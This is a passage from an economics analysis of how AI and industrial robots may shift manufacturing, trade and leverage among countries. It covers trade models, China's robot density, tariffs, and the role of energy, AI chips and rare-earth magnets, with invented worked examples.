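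Filippucci and colleagues estimate AI's effect on productivity in each industry of each country by multiplying three numbers: the productivity gain on tasks done with AI, which they set at 30%, the share of tasks that AI can help with, and the expected rise in the share of firms that use it. If AI could help with 40% of an industry's tasks and adoption rose by 30 percentage points, productivity would rise by 3.6% over the decade. They then feed these gains into a model of trade among 76 economies. The central estimates assume that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. The average gain is about 50% larger if AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did, and about 40% smaller if it spreads as slowly as electricity did.

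The United States, Switzerland and South Korea are near the top of the range. For OECD members in Latin America and in central and eastern Europe, cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain. Filippucci and colleagues also simulate a country that does not adopt AI while all others do. Its imports get cheaper, but foreign rivals undercut its exports, so its people may be able to buy little more than before. The damage is greatest for countries that export knowledge-intensive services such as finance. Imports from countries ahead in AI might also help firms learn to use it. That could triple the productivity gains in some Latin American countries, but only if firms learn much more from imports than earlier research on innovation found.

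These results cover the OECD and the G20, so they leave out most of the poorest countries. According to *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an earlier OECD paper, low- and lower-middle-income countries risk gaining less from AI because they have few of the knowledge-intensive services where most gains arise and often lack digital infrastructure, skills and finance. Filippucci and colleagues also leave reshoring out of their model and keep the share of people in work constant, so their estimates cannot show whether AI will bring production back to rich countries, the pessimists' main concern.

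### Why the models disagree

In the basic model of Alonso and colleagues, in which the poor country falls far behind, both countries make the same good and neither buys parts from the other, so the rich country has no reason to order more from the poor one when robots make it richer. Bastos and colleagues build their model around the rich country's orders from the poor one.

The poor country in Korinek and Stiglitz's model also sells parts, but its wages can still fall. The two models differ in how automation affects the share of revenue that firms spend on parts. Bastos and colleagues assume that this share stays fixed, so spending on parts rises in proportion to sales, while Korinek and Stiglitz assume that automation lowers it. Both are assumptions about technology, and Korinek and Stiglitz's is closer to the truth if engineers redesign a product so that robots can build it from fewer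 bought parts.

The models also treat savings differently. Bastos and colleagues hold each country's trade balance constant, which rules out the outflow of savings that Alonso and colleagues found. They also let firms rent as many robots as they want at a given price, so nobody has to save to pay for the robots and the South loses no investment. If capital does move to where the robots are, these simulations leave out a loss to the South.

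Bastos and colleagues reach more hopeful results than Alonso and colleagues even though they assume that firms can swap workers for robots more easily. They use an elasticity of substitution of 10, far above the range of 1.5 to 3 that Alonso and colleagues consider plausible. But this figure applies only to the tasks that robots can do, which are half of the tasks in one group of industries. Every product also needs the other tasks in a fixed proportion, so once robots do all they can, a firm that wants to double its output has to double its human work as well. In the model of Alonso and colleagues, adding robots alone can raise output.

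### If machines can do nearly every task

Bastos and colleagues also tried a K of 0.8 in the industries that use robots and found the same general pattern. A K close to 1 would give different results. With K at 0.5, robots can at most halve the labour needed for a given amount of work, so an industry employs as many people as before once its output has doubled, but with K at 0.95 its output would have to grow twentyfold. The later recovery of northern wages depends on the tasks that only people can do, so it becomes much less likely as those tasks disappear.

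Low wages in the South would stop attracting orders once robots could do all the work for less than any worker would. Robots rent for the same price everywhere in the model, so the work would then cost the same in every country. Northern firms would still need parts, but they would have no reason to buy them from a low-wage country unless it had some other advantage, such as cheap energy or nearby minerals. The South could not turn to textiles or farming instead if robots could do that work too.

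The economic models of AI would fail for other reasons if employers no longer needed most people. Filippucci and colleagues assume that the share of people in work stays constant. They take their productivity gains from experiments in which AI helped a person do a job, and their baseline counts only the tasks that language models could speed up in 2023. In the WTO's simulations, all groups of workers gain because AI takes over only part of their work.

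Goods from the North would still get cheaper, a benefit of trade that does not depend on K. But to buy them, countries in the South would need exports that do not rely on cheap labour, such as minerals, or income from assets they own abroad.

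## The case that automated production concentrates in China

If robots did the same work at the same price everywhere, firms would choose sites by the costs that still differed. In the landed-cost example, inputs make up 46% of the home plant's cost when people do the work and 78% when robots do it at $10 a unit. Automation also makes it more important to have steady electricity, engineers who can restart a stopped line, and enough orders to keep expensive machines busy. Those who expect production to stay in China argue that the country built up these advantages while its labour was cheap and will keep them now that labour costs more.

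### Why firms gain from being near one another

Agglomeration is the clustering of firms in one place. In an invented example, a workshop that makes plastic housings has fixed costs of $2 million a year and spends another $20 on each housing. If its only customer is a factory that buys 100,000 a year, it must charge $40 per housing to break even. With ten such factories nearby, it can charge $22. A factory that leaves must either pay a new workshop $40 or import housings at about $22 plus freight and tariffs, while the nine that stay pay only 22 cents more. All ten might do as well elsewhere if they moved together, but none gains by moving first.

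Economists were already studying the trade-off between large factories and transport costs in the 1950s. But according to the background paper for Paul Krugman's Nobel Prize (2008), they lacked a model that explained where both firms and their customers end up. *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography* (Krugman, 1991) supplied one. It has two regions. Farmers live in both and stay put, while factory workers move to wherever their pay buys more. Each firm makes its own product, and its cost per unit falls as it makes more, so it builds only one factory. To represent freight costs, the model assumes that part of every shipment disappears on the way.

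Suppose all the factories are in one region and one of them considers moving to the other. It would be the only local producer there, but most of its customers would live far away. Its workers would also want higher pay, because they would have to import every other manufactured good. No factory gains by moving if ν is below 1, where

ν = ½ · τ^(μσ) · [(1+μ) · τ^(σ−1) + (1−μ) · τ^(1−σ)]

Here τ is the share of a shipment that arrives, μ is the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods, and σ measures how readily they switch between products. In this model σ also determines the economies of scale, because average cost is σ/(σ−1) times the cost of making one more unit. The values in the table use μ = 0.3, and a factory inside the cluster has sales of 100.

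| Lost in transit | Average cost above cost of one more unit | Sales of the factory that moves | Sales it needs to cover higher pay | ν | The cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 154 | 123 | 1.25 | breaks up |
| 25% | 33% | 85 | 109 | 0.78 | holds |
| 25% | 17% | 124 | 109 | 1.14 | breaks up |

In the first row, freight costs so much that a factory can profit by moving to the empty region and serving it from there. Cheaper freight lets the cluster supply both regions. Such a cluster forms because factories bring workers, whose spending attracts more factories, until one region has them all. Krugman calls this process "circular causation" in his 1990 working paper of the same title. In the third row, freight is still cheap, but economies of scale are smaller and buyers switch products more readily, so the cluster breaks up again. If flexible robots made small factories nearly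 as cheap to run as large ones, industry could spread out.

This model assumes that factory workers can migrate, so it fits China's provinces better than separate countries. *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, by Krugman and Venables, shows that industry can also cluster in particular countries because firms buy one another's products as inputs. Each new firm is a customer for some of its neighbours and a supplier to others. When transport costs are high, every country has some manufacturing. When they fall below a critical level, industry gathers in a core, and real incomes fall in the countries outside it. If transport becomes cheaper still, incomes converge again, and real incomes in the core may fall.

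Wages drive that last step, because industry has pushed up pay in the core, and once parts are cheap to ship, firms leave for countries where labour costs less. Offshoring to China in recent decades looks much like this. But if robots do the work, lower wages elsewhere no longer draw firms out of the core, and the convergence may not come. In theory, then, automation could keep industry in the country that had most of it when wages stopped mattering.

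Automation would also weaken one of the forces that hold a cluster together. In Krugman's model, factory workers spend their wages near the factories. If robots replaced those workers, that spending would be lost, and the robots' owners may live elsewhere. The links between firms and their suppliers would remain, so the case for China rests mostly on those links.

### Where factories are installing robots

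China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2026*. The densities in the table, in robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, are also IFR figures, reported in Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026). The fall in EU installations is from Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026), and the EU total is calculated from Germany's 41% share of it.

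| | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Density in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 603,000 | +11% | 152 |
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 193 |
| EU | about 60,000 | −11% | 240 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 323 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 452 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,066 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% | 469 |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | – |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% | – |

Factories outside China installed about 249,000 robots in 2025, almost the same number as in 2024, so nearly all of the world's growth came from China. IFR's forecasts leave it unclear whether China's share will keep rising. IFR forecasts 806,000 installations worldwide in 2029, and Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that IFR expects installations in China to grow by an average of 5% to 10% a year. At that rate, China would install between 430,000 and 518,000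 robots in 2029, or 53% to 64% of the world total.

Three industries bought 72% of China's new robots. Electronics makers installed 96,400, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700. Popa reports that textile installations fell by 92%. These figures give little support to the fear that robots are about to take over the work poor countries usually start with.

Chinese robot makers sold 195,000 of the 354,000 robots bought in China in 2025, a 55% share. Their share had risen from 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2024, but it slipped in 2025 because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27%. Foreign governments trying to slow China's automation by withholding robots could therefore have cut off 70% of its supply in 2020, but only 45% in 2025. They might have more leverage than that if Chinese robots contain foreign parts that are hard to replace.

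### Why China's robot density fell from 470 to 166

China's lead in robots disappears when they are counted per worker, though for years the published figures suggested otherwise. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density IFR reports*, for example, put China's density at 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2023, against 429 in Germany and 295 in the United States.

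In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, Michael worked backwards from that figure. China had about 1.76 million industrial robots, so a density of 470 implied only 37 million manufacturing workers. Our World in Data lists the China Statistical Yearbook as IFR's source for Chinese employment, and Michael found a similar number there, 35.8 million. But that number covered only "urban non-private units", a category from the planned economy that excludes private and rural companies. China's 2023 census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people. Dividing the robots by 105 million gives a density of 167.

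In April 2026 the International Federation of Robotics revised China's robot density for 2024, using updated labour data from the country's statistics bureau. The revision changed the number of workers in the calculation but not the number of robots. The new figure of 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers placed China 22nd in the world. The United States had 307 and South Korea had 1,220.

Michael's estimate of 167 robots per 10,000 workers in 2023 is close to IFR's figure of 166, but IFR's is for 2024. IFR reported that density had grown by 17% in a year, which implies a revised figure of about 142 for 2023. China had about 2 million robots in 2024, so a density of 166 implies some 120 million workers. IFR therefore seems to count the self-employed too.

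By 2025 China had reached 193, or 60% of the American figure. If both countries kept up the past year's growth, China would overtake the United States in about five years. Small changes in these numbers deserve some caution, though. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when its factories installed 30,000 robots, so IFR may have revised its data there as well.

The lower density weakens the argument from China's present success. Chinese factories still employ a great many people, so that success is poor evidence about a world in which wages no longer matter. But the lower density also helps the case for China, because its factories have more work left to automate. Jeff Burnstein, the president of A3, a North American automation trade association, told The Robot Report that at its current pace China was likely to advance quickly.

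### What robot counts leave out

IFR counts a small arm that places chips on a circuit board as one robot, the same as a machine that lifts car bodies. Its totals exclude single-purpose machines, which can do much of the work in a factory that makes one product in huge numbers. They also don't measure how many hours a robot runs, how much it produces or whether the factory makes a profit. Robot density also depends on a country's mix of industries. South Korea's is high partly because the country specialises in electronics and cars, the industries that use the most robots.

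The counts assign each robot to the country where it is installed, regardless of who owns it. Carmakers in Brazil installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, about three times as many as the year before, and IFR thinks the most likely reason was investment by Chinese car companies. Those robots add to Brazil's total, but firms in China may receive the profits and make many of the decisions. Chinese companies could therefore come to control more of the world's automated production even if the share located in China fell.

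### The Five-Year Plan and a shrinking workforce

China's parliament adopted the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. In robotics, the plan aims to turn AI research towards physical uses and make robots main drivers of economic growth, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). Thousands of industry and regional plans must follow the national plan. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the national plan calls for large-scale commercial use of AI in manufacturing and logistics, and supports "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a robot or drone, as an industry of the future. It also stresses technological self-reliance and the modernisation of older industries.

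Jane Heffner, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), credits China's success in modernising its industry to a robotics strategy that began ten years ago. She may be right, but Chinese factories had other reasons to automate, including rising wages and booming sales of electronics and electric cars. Heffner is also a vice president at a robot maker, and the industry gains when governments promote robots. The IFR reports that the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, has asked American lawmakers for a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement to buy domestic robots.

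China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade. Without automation, scarcer workers would raise wages and drive factories to countries with younger populations. A factory that replaces retiring workers with robots can stay near its suppliers. Xinhua reports that the IFR expects labour shortages to keep raising China's demand for robots. A government also meets less resistance to automation when it replaces workers who were going to retire anyway. But robots cannot make up for the buyers that an ageing country may also lose.

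China's lead is largest in humanoid robots, which are also the part of the strategy whose economic value is least certain. Chinese firms shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, 97% of the world total, according to a report cited in Xinhua's *China's embodied AI enters critical phase for large-scale application* (2026). Zhang's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official expects production to pass 100,000 for the year. IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoid sales worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025.

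Demand has clearly grown, but the Chinese figures may also cover a wider range of machines. One model, 98 centimetres tall, dances and chats with children and has sold thousands of units online since April. A parcel-sorting humanoid that works in more than ten Chinese logistics centres is more relevant to the argument. In May, the International Federation of Robotics said humanoids' abilities in real production were still limited to demonstrations and pilot projects. It interprets the plan to mean that commercial use will come towards 2030, and expects factories to combine AI with ordinary industrial robots widely over the next five to ten years.

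### Firms that returned from Vietnam and India

American tariffs in 2025 led many firms to move orders out of China, and some have since come back. AsiaOne's *Companies left China to dodge tariffs. Now some are heading back* (2026), a Reuters report from September, describes several of them. Jin Chaofeng, who exports outdoor furniture from Hangzhou, opened a workshop in Ho Chi Minh City in 2024 and closed it this year. Jin had trouble finding equipment in Vietnam and had to import even screws and moulds from China. Overall, the two sites cost about the same.

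Dawang Metals, a metal-casting company in the north-eastern Chinese city of Dandong, lost some orders when an American farm-machinery maker moved them to India. The customer ran into problems there and has returned. Dawang had considered moving some of its own production abroad, but decided against it because it found China's supply chain too hard to replicate. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the US retailer Target had also moved some orders back to Chinese suppliers, but they did not say how much the orders were worth. Others said that the clothing retailer Shein was scaling back in Vietnam. Neither retailer immediately responded to Reuters' questions.

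Buyers gave skilled labour, supplier networks and reliable power as their reasons. Power became more important in 2026, when a crisis in the Middle East raised oil prices. A lawyer in Qingdao who advises manufacturers called the electricity supply in Vietnam and Indonesia unstable. These reasons fit Krugman and Venables' account of why firms stay in an industrial core. However, none of them is about robots, and automation might one day remove skilled labour as a reason.

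Reuters warns that there are no hard data yet on how much business is returning to China. A few companies' experiences don't establish a trend, and several of the people quoted make their living selling Chinese goods. One of them, a sales agent in Ningbo, had seen no increase in American orders.

### Tariffs, overcapacity and political risk

The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, estimated in July 2026 that the United States charged an effective tariff of about 20% on Chinese goods, 13.4% on Indonesian, 6.1% on Vietnamese and 4.5% on Thai. At those rates, and with equal freight, a factory in Vietnam can have costs 13% above a Chinese one and still sell to Americans at the same price. In Indonesia the margin is only 6%. For the automated foreign plant in the landed-cost example, parts that cost 16% more, which is about what Jin found, would cancel Vietnam's tariff advantage. A larger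 tariff gap would change that result. Yu Yangxian, whose company sells electric lockers and vending machines, keeps about an eighth of its capacity in Vietnam and told Reuters that the company could expand there if American tariffs on China jumped.

Automation also lowers the tariff a government needs to bring assembly home. In the landed-cost example, handmade production at home needed a further tariff of $48 a unit to compete. With robots at $10 a unit, $7 is enough, even if parts cost 20% more at home. Final assembly could therefore spread to every country that has a large market and is willing to use tariffs, while the parts still came from China.

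A second difficulty is overcapacity, which factories have when they can make more than they can sell at a price that covers their full cost. Robots can prolong it by giving plants a reason to keep running at lower prices. Before freight, the handmade foreign unit costs $70, and its plant saves all of that by stopping production. The automated unit costs $71, but $10 of that pays for machines the firm has already bought, so its plant loses less by running than by closing at any price above $61. Weak demand at home adds to the pressure to export. China Briefing, a business publication, lists sluggish consumption and declining foreign investment among the problems that the Five-Year Plan is meant to address. Krugman's model places industry near its customers, and a country that has to sell its surplus abroad depends on other governments to let the goods in.

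Those governments may refuse because they fear dependence on China, which has already restricted exports of materials that foreign factories need. As China attracts more production, it gains more leverage, which gives other states more reason to pay for factories elsewhere. Some firms already pay more to keep suppliers outside China. DST Pack, a Polish packaging company, buys 80% of its production from a factory in Shenzhen and the rest from backup plants in the United States and Europe, where a unit costs two to three times as much. Its average unit cost is therefore 20% to 40% higher than if it bought everything from Shenzhen.

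China's rivals are also still attracting investment. Vietnam draws billions of dollars from foreign companies, and electronics and car manufacturers are among those investing in India and Indonesia. India's robot installations grew by an average of 27% a year between 2020 and 2025. Even at that rate, India's annual installations would take about 15 years to reach China's 2025 level.

Mexico has easy access to the American market, but its robot installations have fallen for three years in a row, and in 2024 its factories had 62 robots per 10,000 employees. Firms may still be investing there in plants that rely on people, in which case Mexico's factories would be competing on low wages, the advantage that automation threatens most.

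## The case that energy, compute and materials replace wages as the source of leverage

A factory that runs on robots still needs electricity, chips, motors and raw materials. If machines make labour abundant, the states that control those inputs could gain the income and leverage that low-wage countries lose.

### How income passes to the scarce input

In an invented example, a town makes a product from labour and electricity. Each unit takes one hour of labour and a fixed amount of power, which costs $10 to generate. Buyers will pay $100 a unit for up to 1,500 units a day. The town has 600 hours of labour a day and enough power for 1,000 units, so it makes 600. The power stations have spare capacity, so their owners undercut one another until they charge only what the power costs to generate. Employers compete for workers and bid wages up to $90 an hour. Then robots become available that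 do an hour's labour for $5.

| | Power available for | Units made | Work earns per unit | Power earns per unit | Buyers pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours of human work | 1,000 units | 600 | $90 | $10 | $100 |
| Unlimited robots | 1,000 units | 1,000 | $5 | $95 | $100 |
| Unlimited robots, twice the power stations | 2,000 units | 1,500 | $5 | $10 | $15 |

Once robots do a town's work, the electricity supply limits output, and power station owners can charge $95 for electricity that costs them $10 to produce. The extra $85 is economic rent, meaning income beyond what is needed to keep an input in use. If the town doubles its power stations, the rent disappears and buyers benefit from the lower price.

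Suppose a foreign state owns a fifth of the power stations and threatens to shut them. While people do the work, a shutdown would not reduce output, because the town makes only 600 units and the remaining stations can power 800. With robots, the town would lose 200 of its 1,000 units. After the expansion, the remaining stations could power 1,600 units, so a shutdown would again have no effect on output. Owning a fifth of the supply therefore gives the state leverage only while power is scarce. The state would also have less leverage if firms could easily make the product with less power, but the example assumes they can't.

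*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that land was the bottleneck in production before industrialisation, and that population growth kept pay near subsistence. Industrialisation then made labour the bottleneck, and average pay rose to about 20 times subsistence. In the paper's account, labour would no longer be the bottleneck if machines could do everything a worker does. But if people could make more of every input, no other bottleneck would replace it.

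*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) separates inputs in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and sunlight, from those that people can make more of, such as chips, robots and power plants. It suggests that chips and the factories that make them are likely bottlenecks in the short term, and that matter or energy might be the final one. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) uses a model to show that even a fixed stock of computing power need not earn a permanent rent, because the rent lasts only while demand is high enough to use the stock's full capacity.

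### Energy: speed matters more than price

The table's prices for China, the United States and the EU are International Energy Agency (IEA) figures for energy-intensive industry, as reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The Gulf price is Saudi Arabia's long-standing industrial tariff. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

| | Industrial price, 2024 (US cents per kWh) | Electricity a year (TWh) | New generating capacity, 2024 (GW) |
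|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7.7 | over 10,000 | about 430 |
| United States | 6.3 | about 4,400 | about 50 |
| EU | 11.5 | about 2,800 | about 80 |
| Gulf monarchies | about 5 | about 800 | under 20 |

China has more electricity than any other country and adds the most each year, though its electricity isn't the cheapest. Its consumption passed 10,000 TWh for the first time in 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *China’s electricity consumption surpasses 10 trillion kWh for the first time* (2026). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* puts growth in 2026 at 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States. China's growth is about 550 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. Most of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which produce well below their rated output on average, so the capacity figures somewhat overstate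 its lead.

Electricity price gaps can also change quickly, within the lifetime of a factory. In 2019, EU industry paid about 50% more for electricity than American industry and 20% more than Chinese industry, Balkan Green Energy News reports. By 2025, it paid about twice the American price and roughly 50% more than the Chinese price, according to the IEA's *Affordability and competitiveness take centre stage*.

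Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects data centres will use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, twice the current level, if governments carry out their stated policies. Fewer than 100 projects built only for AI would together need 50 GW, about as much as Britain uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together draw more than the whole grid's current peak load.

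Developers will not build every project for which they request a grid connection. In Texas, requests to connect large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. Spencer and Singh (2026), in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, an IEA report, use the Texas figures to warn that applications are a poor guide to future demand. Developers who do want to build still face long waits. A grid connection takes five to ten years in many places, while gas turbines take about five years to arrive and transformers two to three.

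Waiting for a power connection can cost far more than the difference in power prices. If a 1 GW AI data centre costs $50 billion and its equipment lasts five years, it loses $10 billion of value a year. At full load it uses 8.76 TWh a year, which would cost about $550 million at the American price and $1 billion at the European one. Leaving its chips idle for a year while waiting for a connection would therefore cost the owner as much as paying the higher European price for 22 years. IEA head Fatih Birol likewise expects countries with secure, affordable and rapid access to electricity to have an advantage, according to the agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

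American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating power on site, usually from gas. Spencer and Singh estimate that 15 to 27 GW of such plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Without the grid as a backup, a developer has to build 30% to 70% more generating equipment than the site needs, and still has to wait for turbines. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA expects gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, coal to supply nearly half for Chinese AI centres, and renewables to supply about 70% in the EU. The three regions therefore depend on different fuels and equipment.

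The Gulf has cheap energy and the capital to build with. The Middle East's data-centre pipeline is almost 10 GW, which at full load would use about 88 TWh a year, or a tenth of what the Gulf monarchies now generate. But most of its largest projects are at a very early stage, and the region is at war. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that data centres have become targets in conflict zones. Investors therefore have to weigh ten years of cheap power against the risk that the site will be destroyed.

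### Who designs and makes AI chips, and where they run

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Google, Amazon and AMD design others, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. The American companies mostly leave manufacturing to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints its most advanced chips with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits next to the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it.

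Several states could therefore interrupt the supply of AI chips, and none could easily replace the whole supply chain alone. The chain includes some obscure materials, such as helium, which chipmakers use to cool their equipment and keep it clean. Nothing else works as well for advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until strikes damaged its plants in 2026. Taiwan and South Korea, which make a large majority of advanced semiconductors, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. They have kept production going so far by using inventories and other suppliers.

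A shortage can shift income quickly, as it has with memory chips. According to Spencer and Singh, memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. AI chips caused most of the shortage, because a gigabyte of the high-bandwidth memory they use takes up three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, and the shortage could last at least until late 2027. This corresponds to the second row of the invented town's table, with memory in place of power.

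In 2025, the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters that researchers could identify, and China had about 15%. Such counts miss some sites, especially Chinese ones. China has registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 chips each, but its senior officials have warned against overinvestment and developers have cancelled many projects. The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, and its project pipeline is 2.3 times its installed capacity. Southeast Asia has proposals for more than 6 GW, with Malaysia in the lead.

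A country can host a data centre without controlling much of it. A government in the Gulf could switch off the power to American chips on its territory, but it would need American approval, and probably American companies, to replace them. A factory can rent computing from abroad, which spares a poor country the cost of a data centre but lets whoever runs the service cut the factory off. Robots need some chips on board to react quickly, so a cut-off would probably stop planning and scheduling before it stopped the robots' arms.

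### Rare earths, magnets and robot gears

Electric motors and gears move a robot arm. The motors usually contain strong permanent magnets made with rare earths, 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. The shares below are approximate and refer to the mid-2020s.

| Stage | Main source | Share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mining of rare earths for magnets | China | about 60% |
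| Refining them | China | about 90% |
| Making permanent magnets | China | over 90% |
| Gears for medium and large robot joints | Japan | about 60% from one company, Nabtesco |
| Servo motors | Japan, China and Germany | no dominant country |

China's share grows from one stage to the next, so a country that opens a mine may still have to send its ore to China. A Western robot maker might find other sources of ore, but few factories outside China can turn it into magnets. The table also shows a weak point for China, whose robot makers have long relied on Japanese precision gears, though Chinese gear makers are gaining ground.

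Both kinds of dependence reach beyond robots. New equipment for distributing power inside AI data centres relies on critical inputs from a few producers, notably China, according to Spencer and Singh. A state that supplies these inputs could slow data centre construction even if it controlled no chip factories.

### How much of a car, a shirt or a phone is energy and computing

For energy to replace wages as the main reason to choose a site, it would have to be a large part of what goods cost. The next table assumes round figures for the energy used to make a product, including its materials and parts. It prices all this energy as industrial electricity, which overstates the cost because much of the energy is heat from coal or gas, and that is cheaper.

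| | Retail price | Energy to make it | Cost at the Chinese price | Cost at the EU price | Difference as a share of retail price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $35,000 | 25,000 kWh | $1,925 | $2,875 | 2.7% |
| Shirt | $20 | 10 kWh | $0.77 | $1.15 | 1.9% |
| Phone | $800 | 200 kWh | $15 | $23 | 1.0% |

Even if every step from the steel mill to the paint shop used electricity, moving the whole chain from Europe to China would save less than 3% of the car's price in electricity costs. Tariffs are often several times larger. The final assembly plant uses only about a tenth of the energy needed to make the car, so moving it alone would save around 0.3%.

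Robots would do little to change this. If a robot draws 2 kilowatts on average, its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour more in the EU than in the United States. In the landed-cost example, wages at the two sites differed by $30 an hour. Cheap power attracts industry mainly where electricity makes up a large share of the product's cost. A tonne of aluminium takes about 14,000 kWh to smelt and sells for around $3,000, so power comes to about 36% of its price at Chinese rates and 54% at European ones.

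Computing is also a small cost for most manufacturers today. They typically spend a few percent of revenue on information technology, including software and staff. That could change if AI ran the plant. Suppose each robot in the landed-cost example works at the same speed as the people it replaces and needs an AI chip that rents for $2 an hour. Each unit takes 1.8 hours of robot work, so computing adds $3.60 and raises the home plant's cost from $77 to $80.60, still below the $82 handmade import. At $10 an hour, computing would add $18, about a fifth of the total, and the home plant's product would cost more than the import. The two products cost the same when the chip rents for about $2.80 an hour.

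A shortage of chips could therefore keep some production in low-wage countries for longer. It is hard to predict whether AI will become cheaper or more expensive to run. The computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months, but AI that plans and carries out long tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text generation.

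An input's share of costs is a reasonable guide to where firms will build, but a bad guide to leverage, which depends on what stops when the input is missing. An electric car's motor may contain $100 worth of magnets, about 0.3% of the price of a $35,000 car, yet the manufacturer cannot finish the car without them. Cheap magnets will hardly persuade a carmaker to move to China, but China could stop the carmaker's production line by withholding them. Of energy, compute and materials, materials are the least likely to replace wages in deciding where factories go, but they may give a state the most power over factories elsewhere.

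### Who would gain and who would lose

Mineral refiners and chip makers would gain most clearly, because their customers have few alternatives. The refiners are mainly in China, and the chip makers mainly in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Countries that export ore without refining it would gain less, since a refiner with 90% of the market can push down the price it pays them.

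Energy exporters are a more doubtful case. Tankers can carry oil almost anywhere, but electricity travels only as far as the grid does. A country with cheap power must usually export it indirectly, by using it to produce aluminium or run data centres, and that takes capital. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Norway have that capital, while many poorer countries with good solar or hydropower potential do not.

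AI will do little to help sellers of oil and gas in general. Data centres will use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and share prices since the launch of ChatGPT suggest that investors consider AI's demand too small to lift the energy sector as a whole. Investors do expect AI to help makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, whose value has become more closely tied to AI. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025.

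War may even have weakened the exporters' position, because customers who fear losing a supply look for ways to do without it. Much of the Gulf's oil and gas leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, and the 2026 crisis there caused what the IEA calls the largest energy shock in history. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that many countries now treat electrification and domestic energy as a matter of security, and that a stronger response could bring a steeper decline for oil and gas.

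The clearest losers would be countries with many workers and expensive power. Industry in Pakistan paid about 13.5 cents per kWh in 2024, more than in the EU and over twice as much as in India. Low wages have helped its exporters compete despite that price. If wages stopped mattering, Pakistan would have little to offset its expensive power, though energy is a small share of the cost of a shirt, which suggests that power prices alone would not ruin its textile trade. Unreliable supply would probably hurt more, because it leaves expensive machines idle.

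Economies that gain from AI investment also come to depend on it. Oxford Economics' *How trade shapes the winners and losers of AI boom* (2026) simulates both a boom and a downturn in AI investment. In both cases, trade reacts most in economies that supply the AI industry, from raw materials to finished equipment, and less in countries with little industry. Taiwan and South Korea would presumably suffer early if investors lost interest in data centres.

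### Can other countries build their own?

Given money and time, almost any country can build power stations and data centres, and many could refine rare earths. Rare-earth ores exist on several continents, the refining methods are not secret, and solar panels work in most places where people live. Wage advantages lasted for decades because a poor country could not raise its wages to the rich world's level, and a rich country could not cut its own, without transforming its economy. Nothing comparable stops a rich country from building a magnet factory. In the invented town, the power station owners earned their $85 rent only until someone built more power stations.

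The usual reply is that the time it takes to build is itself a source of leverage. A government facing a cut-off cares about next month's output as well as next decade's. Roughly,

Loss from a cut-off = value of output per day × (days needed to replace the supply − days of stock)

Suppose a factory that makes $1 million worth of goods a day has 60 days' supply of magnets when its supplier cuts it off. If a new source takes two years to set up, the factory loses 670 days of output, worth $670 million. At the 0.3% share in the car example, the missing magnets are worth only $3,000 a day. Few firms would refuse a concession that cost less than the lost output, and governments would face pressure to make one on their behalf.

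But customers can protect themselves cheaply. A full two-year stock of magnets would cost about $2.2 million, and the loss it would guard against is 300 times as large. The smaller an input's share of costs, the cheaper it is to stockpile or to buy from an expensive backup supplier. Materials may therefore give a state great leverage once, over customers who have not prepared. Whether that happens in practice depends on how states have used such controls and how their targets have responded.

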